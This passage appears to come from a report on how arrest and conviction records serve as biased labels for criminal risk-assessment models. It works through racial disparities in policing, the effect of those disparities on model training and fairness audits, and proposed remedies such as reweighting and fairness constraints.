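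Minor disorder offences are harder to assess because there is no good count of the conduct. The National Academies calculate that in 2019 police made 670 arrests for drunkenness or disorderly conduct per 100,000 American Indians, 219 per 100,000 Black people and 119 per 100,000 White people. Such arrests made up 17 percent of arrests of American Indians and about 6 percent of arrests of White people. The figures alone do not show how much of the difference comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

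### The case for violent arrests

Because of these problems, many researchers who test risk tools now use rearrest for violence instead of rearrest for any offence. As Fogliato and colleagues describe the debate, the criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that arrests for violence could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime. There are three arguments for this view. First, the racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Second, several studies of violent crimes known to the police found that police were less likely to arrest Black offenders than White offenders. Third, officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for violence than for a minor offence.

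Beck compared arrests with victims' reports for violent crimes other than murder in 2018. In Beck's figures, "White" and "Black" exclude people whom the data identify as Hispanic.

| | Offenders victims described | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All nonfatal violence** | | | |
| Black | 29% | 35% | 33% |
| White | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 14% | 13% | 18% |
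| **Excluding simple assault** | | | |
| Black | 36% | 43% | 36% |
| White | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 12% | 21% |

For the more serious crimes in the lower half of the table, Black people made up 36 percent of both the offenders victims described and the people arrested. White people made up 44 percent of the offenders described and 39 percent of those arrested, a difference that was not statistically significant. Black people were only about 13 percent of the population, but police choices about whom to arrest could not have produced most of this overrepresentation, because it also appears in victims' descriptions. *One in Five*, a report by the Sentencing Project, an advocacy group that campaigns to reduce imprisonment, also concludes that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for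 property crimes.

How closely arrests match victims' reports depends partly on whether researchers count incidents or offenders. Victims described at least one Black offender in about 25 percent of violent incidents, but Black people made up 29 percent of individual offenders, because incidents involving Black offenders had more offenders on average. Beck counted offenders, which is the better comparison with a count of arrests.

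Arrests match reported offending least closely for Hispanic people, who accounted for 21 percent of arrests for serious violence but 12 percent of offenders in incidents reported to the police. Beck cautions that victims often could not tell whether an offender was Hispanic, so some of the people they described as White or Black may appear as Hispanic in the arrest figures. The same problem makes the White figures less certain.

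The first and last columns can also match because errors cancel out. For serious violence, victims described about 82 Black offenders for every 100 White ones. The ratio rose to 105 per 100 in incidents that reached the police, then fell to 93 per 100 among people arrested. Sampling error and the confusion over Hispanic offenders make these figures imprecise, but the National Academies also interpreted the survey as evidence that crimes are more likely to enter official records when victims perceive the offender as Black.

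### Arrest rates in sixteen states

Fogliato and colleagues tested the arrest stage directly. They examined violent incidents from 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that had submitted all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. They kept only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White, and dropped cases that police had closed without an arrest for exceptional reasons, such as a victim's refusal to cooperate. This left almost 3.5 million incidents, about three-quarters of them simple assaults.

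| Offence | Police arrested this share of White offenders | Police arrested this share of Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| All five offences | 56% | 42% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Police were almost twice as likely to arrest a White robber as a Black one, while the gaps for murder and rape were small. So among robberies and assaults that the police knew about, arrests understated Black offending relative to White offending, which is the opposite of what happens with drug offences.

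Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate mainly for Black offenders.

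To see how large this effect can be, suppose race made no difference to arrest anywhere in Tennessee, and the rest of the state had Nashville's arrest rate. The statewide rate for Black offenders would be 0.51 × 26 + 0.49 × 54, or about 40 percent. For White offenders it would be 0.05 × 26 + 0.95 × 54, or about 53 percent. The gap would be 13 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 20.

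Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Its police made an arrest in 20 percent of simple assaults, compared with 43 percent in the rest of the state. Detroit accounted for 36 percent of the incidents with Black offenders but only 2 percent of those with White offenders. But location did not explain the whole gap. In South Carolina, the gap was large both in the main cities and in the areas around them. Across the 16 states, arrest rates generally still differed by race within individual police agencies, and were usually higher for White offenders.

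It is less clear why police agencies with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. One explanation Fogliato and colleagues consider is that police put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims. Most violence in the data was between people of the same race, and arrest rates were highest when both people were White and lowest when both were Black. Another possibility is that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The limited evidence does not support this, since the share of cases closed because a victim would not cooperate did not differ by race. Agencies may also keep records differently or work under different laws. Some places require an arrest when police respond to domestic violence, which would raise the arrest rate for simple assault.

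The study also used a regression model to test whether the circumstances of each crime explained the gap. The model included the victim's age, sex and race, the use of weapons, injuries and features of the police agency. With these held constant, White offenders' odds of arrest were still about 27 percent higher for robbery, but only 3 or 4 percent higher for assault. Fogliato and colleagues then re-estimated the model on different mixes of cases and found that the direction of the result could change. For simple assault and rape with Black victims, for example, being White appeared to lower the chance of arrest. They concluded that the model could not isolate an effect of race.

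Lantz and Wenger studied incidents in which Black and White people offended together and found that police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. Comparing people within the same incident removes many differences in place, victim and type of crime. Such differences, rather than police leniency, may therefore explain the lower arrest rates for Black offenders found elsewhere.

The data have other weaknesses. The 16 states are not representative of the country. Some agencies may not have submitted incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. Police recorded most Hispanic people as White. The study also leaves out group incidents, in which Black people made up 43 percent of offenders in Beck's figures, compared with 22 percent of lone offenders. It starts with crimes the police already know about, so it cannot detect any bias in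 reporting.

### How the mix of offences changes the bias

The label in the COMPAS dispute, a new arrest for any offence, combines offences that arrests measure with different errors, so the direction of its overall bias depends on the mix of offences. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, one Black and one White, and in each group 100 people commit a robbery and another 100 commit a drug offence. Police arrest 36 percent of the White robbers and 19 percent of the Black ones, as in the 16 states, but 5 percent of the White drug offenders and 10 percent of the Black ones. This produces 41 arrests in the White group and 29 in the Black group. If 20 people in each group instead commit a robbery and 400 commit a drug offence, the same arrest rates produce about 27 arrests in the White group and 44 in the Black group.

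Real estimates for all arrests together are rare. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, made one for Chicago and Seattle. They used differences in how readily officers make arrests to infer the racial make-up of everyone at risk of arrest, including people whom officers let go. Black people made up 56 percent of those arrested but an estimated 49 percent of those at risk. If both figures are right, Black people at risk were about a third more likely to be arrested than others at risk. This is compatible with the lower arrest rates for Black offenders in the 16 states, because the two studies cover different places and offences.

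The bias in arrest labels also depends on the area the records cover. A tool built on records from all of Tennessee would combine Memphis, where police made an arrest in a quarter of simple assaults, with Nashville, where they did so in half. Its label would understate reoffending more in Memphis than in Nashville, and so more for Black defendants than for White ones. A tool built only on Memphis records would still miss most assaults, but at similar rates for both groups. ProPublica's data came from a single county in Florida, so statewide gaps elsewhere are a poor guide to the bias in its labels.

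The direction of bias in arrests is therefore an empirical question for each dataset. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They found that most tests of risk tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, despite longstanding doubts. They identified several ways in which biased arrest records could bias a tool, including through its inputs, but concluded that little research had tried to measure the resulting bias. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) are among the few who have tried, by estimating the offences that arrest records miss.

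### Are convictions a better measure?

A conviction requires more proof than an arrest. An officer needs only probable cause to arrest someone, whereas a court must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt or accept a guilty plea. Using convictions instead of arrests as the label should therefore mark fewer innocent people as offenders, but it also misses guilty people whose cases prosecutors drop.

Suppose police arrest 100 people, of whom 90 are guilty, and courts convict 60 of the guilty and 2 of the innocent. Using convictions instead of arrests as the label reduces the share of innocent people among those with a positive label from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but it also reduces the number of guilty people labelled positive from 90 to 60. Convictions also miss offences that never led to an arrest or charge. If police detect drug offences twice as often in one neighbourhood as in another,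 and courts convict the same share of those arrested in each, the convictions will have the same two-to-one bias as the arrests.

Most convictions are also reached without a trial to test the evidence. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) reports that more than 99 percent of criminal cases in North Carolina end in a negotiated plea. Prosecutors there usually decide what to offer after reading the arresting officer's report, so an error in the report can carry through to the conviction.

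Harrington and Shaffer model how this happens. An officer's report gives a signal of how serious an offence was:

s = θ + γ + ε,

where θ is the true seriousness, γ is the officer's bias against the defendant's racial group and ε is random error. A prosecutor who knew γ could subtract it. One who treats the report as ground truth passes γ on to the charge and sentence.

Harrington and Shaffer tested this by studying the adoption of body-worn cameras, which give prosecutors a separate record of what happened. North Carolina's counties adopted cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, so the study compared changes in counties that adopted them with changes over the same period in counties that had not yet done so. After counties adopted cameras, the rate at which courts sent Black people to prison fell 10.5 percent, while the rate for White people did not change significantly. The racial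 gap in imprisonment narrowed 14 percent, and the effects on convictions were similar.

Changes in arrests accounted for only about a sixth of the effect on imprisonment. Most of the effect came from charging, dismissal and sentencing. In interviews, prosecutors described footage that contradicted written reports. One officer had justified a stop by claiming that a man made "furtive movements", but the video showed him just sitting there.

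The researchers also surveyed 203 prosecutors and linked their answers to the cases they had handled. Before the cameras were introduced, prosecutors who felt most certain, after reading a police report, of what had happened produced larger racial gaps in imprisonment than colleagues who handled the same rotation of cases. Afterwards, the gaps fell to a level previously seen only among the most sceptical prosecutors.

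Delays in funding mostly determined when counties adopted cameras, and trends in arrests and sentences had been similar in early and late adopters, though adoption was not random. A study by Bollman in Virginia found that, among people who had been arrested, cameras had little effect on conviction or imprisonment. Harrington and Shaffer suggest this may be because cameras reduced minor arrests, leaving a more serious mix of cases. In their own results, the racial gap in convictions could have narrowed because prosecutors were better informed, because officers who knew the camera was on wrote more accurate reports, or both. Either way, some of the earlier gap came from how police had described events. The remaining gap could reflect differences in conduct, bias that cameras do not correct, or both.

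Wrongful convictions are even harder to count than wrongful arrests. An innocent defendant may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence, and the resulting record looks the same as a guilty person's. Exonerations give only a minimum count, because they omit undiscovered mistakes. They are also most likely when someone keeps investigating after the verdict, which is more common for murder than for shoplifting. Even an accurate error rate for murder convictions would therefore be a poor guide to the error rate for the minor convictions that make up much of a typical criminal record.

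## What happens when a model is trained on a biased label

A model fitted to arrest records estimates the chance of arrest, even if the people using it treat the score as a chance of offending. If police miss the same share of everyone's offences, the scores are too low but still put people in the right order. If police miss a larger share of offences in some places or groups than in others, the order can also be wrong, and more data or inputs may not correct it.

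### The detection identity

Assume for now that police never arrest an innocent person. Someone then has a new arrest on record only if he offended and police caught him. For people with inputs x, this gives

Pr(Y = 1 | x) = q(x) × Pr(Y* = 1 | x),

where q(x) is the detection rate, here the chance that police arrest someone with inputs x if he offends. The model estimates the left-hand side, and arrest records alone cannot separate the two factors on the right. A recorded risk of 12 percent could mean that 15 percent of people offend and police catch 80 percent of them, or that 40 percent offend and police catch 30 percent.

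Training a model on arrests does little damage if police catch the same share of offenders everywhere. If that share is 30 percent, a person with a 20 percent chance of offending gets a score of 6 percent, and a person with a 60 percent chance gets 18 percent. A court that knew the detection rate could lower its threshold to match. But if police catch 80 percent of offenders like the first person and 15 percent of offenders like the second, the scores are 16 and 9 percent, so the person more likely to offend gets the lower score.

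If police also arrest a share e of the people who did not offend, the recorded risk becomes e + (q(x) − e) × Pr(Y* = 1 | x). *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that errors of this kind still leave people within a group correctly ranked by their risk of offending, provided that the error rates are the same for everyone in the group and offenders are more likely than innocent people to be arrested.

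Collecting more records does not remove the bias. Suppose 40 percent of a group offend and police catch a quarter of them, so the recorded rate is 10 percent. An estimate of the recorded rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and about 0.3 points with 10,000. Both estimates centre on 10 percent, which is 30 points below the true rate, so the larger sample only makes the developers more confident in the wrong number. A more flexible model does not remove the bias either, because fitting the recorded risk more closely includes fitting the differences in detection.

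### Two areas with the same offending

Two hypothetical areas have 1,000 people each. In both, half the people have a 0.6 chance of offending in each period, and the other half have a 0.2 chance. The areas differ only in policing. An offence has a 0.8 chance of leading to arrest in the heavily policed area and a 0.3 chance in the other.

A clean record is better evidence of good conduct where police catch most offenders. In the heavily policed area, someone in the high-offending half has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of an arrest in the first period, and someone in the low-offending half has a 0.16 chance. So 260 high offenders and 420 low offenders finish the period with no arrest, and high offenders make up 38 percent of the people with clean records. Elsewhere, by the same calculation, 410 high offenders and 470 low offenders have clean records, so high offenders make up 47 percent.

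People with clean records in the heavily policed area are therefore less likely to offend in the next period (35.3 percent against 38.6 percent). But they are more likely to be arrested (28.2 percent against 11.6 percent), because police there catch a much larger share of those who offend. The table also includes people who already have an arrest.

| Area and record | People | Chance of offending next | Score if the model uses area | Score if the model ignores area |
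|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, no past arrest | 680 | 35.3% | 28.2% | 18.8% |
| Elsewhere, no past arrest | 880 | 38.6% | 11.6% | 18.8% |
| Heavily policed, past arrest | 320 | 50% | 40% | 33.2% |
| Elsewhere, past arrest | 120 | 50% | 15% | 33.2% |

Suppose a court can supervise 440 of these 2,000 people and chooses those with the highest scores. If the model ignores area, the court supervises everyone with a past arrest. On average, 220 of them would offend, and police would arrest 146. If the model uses area, the court supervises the 320 people with a past arrest in the heavily policed area and fills the remaining 120 places with people from the same area who have clean records. About 202 of them would offend, and police would arrest 162. Adding area therefore makes the model better at identifying people who would be arrested but worse at identifying people who would offend,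 even though everyone's area is recorded correctly.

If the court knew the detection rates, it could recover the true risks by dividing each score by the matching rate (28.2 / 0.8 = 35.3 and 11.6 / 0.3 = 38.6). Arrest records do not contain those rates, but under some assumptions they can show how the rates compare. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) describes such a method for undiagnosed abuse. It assumes that each group has its own constant detection rate, and that people with the same features are equally likely to be true cases whatever their group. Any difference between groups in the recorded rates for people with the same features must then come from detection, so one can estimate the ratio of the groups' true rates without knowing either rate.

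The method would not quite work here if the arrest record were the only feature, because the same record indicates different conduct in the two areas. Among people with no past arrest, recorded risk differs between the areas by a factor of 2.4, but detection rates differ by a factor of 2.7.

### When to leave an input out

In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove that when a label is biased, giving a model more inputs can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Developers often include every available input because they expect useful ones to improve predictions and useless ones to do no harm.

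Let S(X) be the best prediction of the label from inputs X, and S(X, Z) the best prediction after adding another input, Z. Their theorem compares how well the two predict the true outcome, using average squared error. In this report's notation, and with one term rearranged, it is

E[(S(X, Z) − Y*)²] − E[(S(X) − Y*)²] = E[Var(S(X, Z) | X)] − 2E[Cov(S(X, Z), Y* | X)].

The left-hand side is the increase in error from adding Z. On the right, the variance term measures how much Z spreads out the scores of people who are otherwise alike, and it is never negative. The covariance term measures whether those among them with higher scores also tend to have higher true outcomes. If the average covariance is zero or negative, adding Z cannot reduce the error, and it increases the error whenever it changes the scores.

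The proof starts by expanding a prediction's average squared error into E[S²] − 2E[S × Y*] + E[Y*²]. The last term is the same for both predictions. Both predictions also have the same average as the label, so the difference in E[S²] is the extra variance that Z creates. The difference in E[S × Y*] reduces to the covariance among people who share the same X.

In the two-area example, adding area creates an extra spread of 0.008, and the covariance is −0.001. The average squared error therefore rises by 0.008 − 2(−0.001) = 0.010.

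The rule is simpler if Z is a single input and the score is linear in Z. Dropping Z then reduces the error if, among people with the same other inputs, Z is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The equation implies that dropping Z also reduces the error when its covariance with the true outcome has the same sign as its covariance with the label but is less than half as large. Including an input can therefore increase the error even when the input is a real but weak sign of offending.

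Developers can calculate the correlation with the label from their data, but not the correlation with the true outcome. To show how the two could differ, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a model in which a person's arrests depend on his behaviour and on how heavily police patrol his neighbourhood. With their settings, and with no effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, heavy policing has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour among people with the same arrest history. The covariance with behaviour is negative because, as in the two-area example, it takes fewer offences to build up a given record where police are more active.

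The usual advice to include every input still holds if the label equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the inputs. Such noise shifts the predictions with and without an extra input by the same amount, so the extra input cannot make the prediction of the true outcome worse. Missed offences are not exactly this kind of noise, because only people who offend can have an offence missed. But the theorem implies that extra inputs are also harmless when the detection rate, q, is constant. Every score is then the true risk multiplied by q, and an added input reduces the error by q(2 − q) times the variation in true risk that it reveals. An added input can make predictions worse when it also carries information about detection.

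### Two case studies

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 people whom police in a large American county had arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so they simulated it. Each person offended with probability

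logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and logit⁻¹ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The value of ρ sets how the district relates to offending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. With ρ = −1, for example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 percent chance of offending if his arrest was outside such a district and a 21 percent chance if it was inside one.

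The model without location ranked people's simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This doesn't settle whether a real tool should use location, because the researchers chose ρ themselves. The two-area example gives a reason to expect a fairly small negative ρ, since the difference in offending among people there with no past arrest corresponds to a ρ of about −0.14. But ρ could be positive if police patrol an area heavily because more people offend there.

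The other case study used health data that included a measure of the true outcome. Its models selected patients for a programme of extra support by predicting their future medical costs, a label that understates the needs of people with poor access to care. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

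This is stronger evidence than the simulation, since the researchers did not choose how need related to the inputs. However, the public dataset contains synthetic values that approximate the original records, to protect patients' privacy. The comparison also removed 22 inputs together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm.

### Prior arrests and convictions as inputs

Leaving area out of the two-area model removes only part of the bias, because a person's past arrests also depend on where he lives. Without area, the average score is 23.4 percent in the heavily policed area and 20.6 percent in the other, although 40 percent of people offend in both. The gap is much smaller than when the model includes area, which gives averages of 32 and 12 percent, but people in the heavily policed area still get higher scores for the same conduct.

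This remaining gap comes from feature bias, which is error in an input. Feature bias is hard to notice when the label has the same error. Across the two areas, people with a past arrest are 76 percent more likely than others to have a new arrest, but only 34 percent more likely to offend. Prior convictions would have the same problem, because they reflect the bias in arrests.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that feature bias is usually easier to repair than label bias, which they call perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They imagine a Black and a White defendant who have sold drugs equally often and pose the same risk. The Black defendant is likely to have more drug arrests, so a model that treats all arrests alike gives him a higher score. They propose adding race as an input or fitting a separate model for each group. If the label is accurate, the fitted model will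 give less weight to a Black defendant's drug arrests, because those arrests are followed by less reoffending in the data.

The two-area example, with area in place of race, shows why the condition about the label is essential. If the developers had an accurate record of who offended in the next period, adding area would repair the feature bias. People with clean records would get the correct scores of 35.3 and 38.6 percent, and everyone with a past arrest would get 50 percent. When the label is arrest, which is biased, adding area makes matters worse, because it gives people with clean records scores of 28.2 and 11.6 percent, which put them in the wrong order.

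Correcting a model by race has other difficulties, even with an accurate label. American law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as presumptively suspect. The correction also works only on average. A Black defendant from a lightly policed suburb may have few undeserved arrests on his record, but the model would discount his record as much as any other Black defendant's. No adjustment can restore information about offences that police never recorded.

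### Reweighting the records

Some researchers try to correct label bias during training, without finding a better label. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) presents a procedure that leaves every label unchanged but gives some cases more weight than others. The procedure trains a model, measures how far it departs from a chosen fairness rule, adjusts the weights to reduce the departure, and repeats. One such rule is demographic parity, which requires the model to make positive predictions equally often in each group. If one group receives too few, the procedure gives more weight to that group's positively labeled cases and less to its negatively labeled ones.

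Jiang and Nachum prove that this is equivalent to training on the true labels, though on a somewhat different mix of people. The proof requires that the true labels satisfy the fairness rule, and that the recorded labels be as close to the true ones as possible, given how far the recorded labels depart from the rule. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They have in mind someone who tries to label accurately but is biased against one group.

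Arrests can violate the closeness assumption even when groups offend equally. For example, 40 percent of people might offend in each of two neighbourhoods, while the recorded rates are 20 and 10 percent. Reweighting could make the rates equal, but only at 20 percent or less, because the method does not account for offences that police missed in both places. If the groups do not offend equally, enforcing parity would introduce a new error.

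Reweighting worked well in an experiment where the researchers knew the true labels. They took a standard set of images of handwritten digits and labelled a random 20 percent of the training images as 2s. A model trained on these labels classified 88.2 percent of new images correctly, compared with 97.9 percent for a model trained on the true labels. Reweighting raised the figure to 96.2 percent. But to do this, the researchers specified that 2s should make up 10 percent of the predictions, which was their share of the true labels, and nobody has an equivalent figure for offending.

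When Jiang and Nachum reweighted the COMPAS data for demographic parity, the measured violation fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and the error rate rose from 31.5 to 35.4 percent. This shows that the procedure can enforce parity. Because they counted errors against recorded recidivism, the result doesn't show whether the procedure brought the predictions closer to what people did.

### Fairness constraints

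A fairness constraint restricts the fitting procedure to models that pass a fairness test. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that one such constraint, equal opportunity, can improve accuracy on the true outcome when one group's labels are biased, even though developers usually expect fairness constraints to reduce accuracy. Equal opportunity requires the model to identify the same share of positive cases in each group, which means equal false negative rates.

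Suppose a quarter of an employer's applicants belong to Group B and the rest to Group A. In each group, 80 percent of the applicants whom the best possible rule would accept are suitable, but a biased assessor has recorded half of Group B's suitable applicants as unsuitable. Of every 100 Group B applicants the best rule would accept, 80 are therefore suitable but only 40 are labelled suitable. Accepting all 100 produces 60 recorded errors and rejecting them all produces 40, so a model that minimises recorded errors rejects them all.

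Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejected everyone in Group B would also have to reject everyone in Group A. For every 100 applicants in Group B whom the best rule would accept, there are 300 in Group A, of whom 240 are suitable. Rejecting all 400 would produce 40 recorded errors in Group B and 240 in Group A, for a total of 280. Accepting them all would produce 60 in each group, for a total of 120. The accurate labels in the larger group therefore keep the model close to the best rule in the smaller one.

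Let r be Group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule and ν the share of Group B's positive cases that the assessor recorded as negative. With no other bias, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovering the best rule is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, r = 0.25, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, which gives 0.40, so the constraint works. Sharma and Deshpande later proved that Blum and Stangl's general conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to any data and any class of models, provided the most accurate model in the class is fair on the true data and meets a robustness condition.

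The original proof makes strong assumptions. Both groups must have the same true base rate, and Group A's labels must be accurate. The errors in Group B's labels must all turn positives into negatives, and they must affect suitable applicants at random, regardless of their other characteristics. Group B's recorded positives are then a random sample of its true positives, so the false negative rate calculated from the biased labels is correct.

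The assumption of equal base rates may be reasonable for some offences, and Blum and Stangl point to alleged crimes with very different arrest rates but similar rates of occurrence. The assumption of random errors is much harder to defend. Whether police detect an offence depends on where people live and how they offend, and a model's inputs often contain information about both. Police also miss offences in every group, so there may be no Group A whose labels are accurate.

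Blum and Stangl show that also requiring equal false positive rates, the error rate balance from the COMPAS dispute, can exclude the best rule. When the model accepts a suitable applicant whom the assessor recorded as unsuitable, the data count this as a false positive, so the best rule appears to make more false positives in Group B than in Group A.

Labels that are wrong in both directions cause a further problem. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that when two groups differ only in that one has noisy labels, a parity constraint can reduce accuracy for the group with accurate labels. Suppose half the people in each group are true positives, and 30 percent of the labels in the noisy group are reversed at random. A model that predicts every true outcome correctly would identify all the recorded positives in the accurate group but only 70 percent in the noisy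 one, because the other 30 percent are really negatives. One way to satisfy equal opportunity would be to miss 30 percent of the positives in the accurate group. Wrongful arrests can have this effect if they are more common in one group than another.

Reweighting can also fail when types of bias combine. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of the people in each group are truly positive, so 400 people from Group B would include 100 positives. The assessor records half of these positives as negatives, and two-thirds of the 300 people who are truly negative never enter the data. The data then contain 50 recorded positives among 200 people, which is still a quarter. Reweighting Group B to match Group A's rate would change nothing, although half of the people who are truly positive have the wrong label.

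### When more data or more proxies make things worse

Another common remedy is to collect more data, especially about a group for which the model performs badly. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tested five procedures for choosing which cases to label next, three of which aimed to reduce differences between groups. One experiment used American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers treated income as a biased label for what people deserved to earn given their skills. They simulated the true outcome by changing randomly chosen women's labels until women had positive labels as often as men.

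The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the recorded labels, but less accurate for women when judged by the simulated true outcome. As one of the fairness procedures added data, the first gap narrowed and the second widened. A procedure that collects more data on whichever group has the lower accuracy on the recorded labels would therefore have focused on men.

Li and colleagues found a similar reversal in 1,471 social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. With more data, the recorded accuracy gap between posts in African American English and other posts shrank towards zero while the true gap grew. The researchers deliberately took each post's label from the most biased labeller available, so the experiment shows what can happen in a bad case rather than how large the effect usually is.

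The harm label bias does to a group also depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues changed positive labels to negative for disadvantaged groups in several training sets. They left the test labels unchanged and measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of positive cases that a model identifies. They removed the protected attribute from the inputs, then measured how well the remaining inputs predicted it. They scored this as the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of people from different groups, which is 50 percent for guessing.

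| Data and groups | How well other inputs predict the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of positives changed | Gap with all positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, men and women | 93% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, White and Black defendants | 69% | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

When other inputs reveal a person's group, the model can fit the biased labels closely for the group with biased labels and leave its predictions for everyone else almost unchanged. When those inputs reveal little about group membership, the biased labels affect predictions for both groups. In the COMPAS data, none of the changes in the gap was statistically significant, but the true positive rate fell for both Black and White defendants, so the small change in the gap does not mean that the biased labels were harmless.

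In the COMPAS experiment, a positive label meant no recorded reoffence, so changing it in effect added a false arrest to a Black defendant's record. This also differs from the usual worry, which is that records miss offences. The experiment treated recorded recidivism as the correct answer in the test set, so it measured only the effect of the added bias, not of any bias already in the data.

Removing the input most strongly correlated with group membership greatly reduced unfairness by marital status in the income data. It made almost no difference in a dataset on employment and race, where the other inputs were weak proxies. In the marital status comparison, when 20 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, leaving that group out of the training data made the gap 0.13 smaller.

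## What happens when fairness is tested against a biased label

Auditors usually test a tool for fairness by counting its errors against the same kind of records it was trained on. If police miss a larger share of offences in one group than in another, the audit can find a bias that does not exist. It can also pass a tool that treats innocent people in the two groups differently. Researchers have tried to estimate how much these gaps in the records could change findings about real tools, including COMPAS.

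### A perfect tool that fails

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 released defendants, and 300 people in each group reoffend. Police arrest 60 percent of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 40 percent in the lightly policed group, and they never arrest an innocent person. A tool flags all 600 reoffenders and no one else. An auditor sees only the flags and the arrests.

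| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an arrest | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged, no arrest | 120 | 180 |
| Not flagged, no arrest | 700 | 700 |
| False positive rate on the records | 120 of 820, or 14.6% | 180 of 880, or 20.5% |
| Positive predictive value on the records | 180 of 300, or 60% | 120 of 300, or 40% |

On both measures, the tool looks biased against the lightly policed group because the audit counts each reoffender whom police missed as a false positive. To lower that group's false positive rate to 14.6 percent, the developers would have to stop flagging some people who did reoffend.

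A test of statistical significance would not reveal the mistake. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) develops such tests and applies them to models trained on data from the National Institute of Justice. The models were significantly biased against Black people by several measures, but by others they were unbiased, or biased against White people. These tests can show that a gap is too large to be chance. But with 1,000 people in each group, the gap between 14.6 and 20.5 percent is also statistically significant, even though a perfect tool produced it.

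### A biased tool that passes

Now suppose a second tool flags 75 percent of the people with an arrest and 25 percent of the people without one, in both groups. It therefore has error rate balance on the arrest records. Suppose it also flags 75 percent of the reoffenders whom police missed, the same share as of those they caught.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of those with an arrest | 135 of 180 (75%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
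| Flagged, of those without an arrest | 205 of 820 (25%) | 220 of 880 (25%) |
| Flagged, of the reoffenders police missed | 90 of 120 (75%) | 135 of 180 (75%) |
| Flagged, of those who did not reoffend | 115 of 700 (16.4%) | 85 of 700 (12.1%) |

Someone who does not reoffend is about 35 percent more likely to get a flag in the heavily policed group, but the audit finds no difference. This is because the people without an arrest include both innocent people and reoffenders whom police missed. If ρ is the share of people without an arrest who did reoffend, then

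recorded false positive rate = (1 − ρ) × true false positive rate + ρ × share of missed reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Here ρ is 15 percent in the heavily policed group and 20 percent in the other. The better a tool is at identifying reoffenders the police missed, the higher its recorded false positive rate. This effect is larger where police miss more reoffenders.

A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would do even better in the audit, with no recorded errors in either group. But it would miss 40 percent of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 60 percent in the other.

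### Putting bounds on the true error rates

Nobody can audit a real tool against actual reoffending, because that requires knowing who reoffended without being arrested. Researchers can instead use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how the results would change under different assumptions about those people. Fogliato and colleagues developed one for risk assessment tools in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*.

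The method depends on the number of hidden reoffenders, people who reoffended but have no new arrest. The parameter α is the share of a group who are hidden reoffenders, which equals the true reoffending rate minus the recorded one. It is the sum of α₁, the share of the group who are hidden reoffenders with a flag, and α₀, the share who are hidden reoffenders without one.

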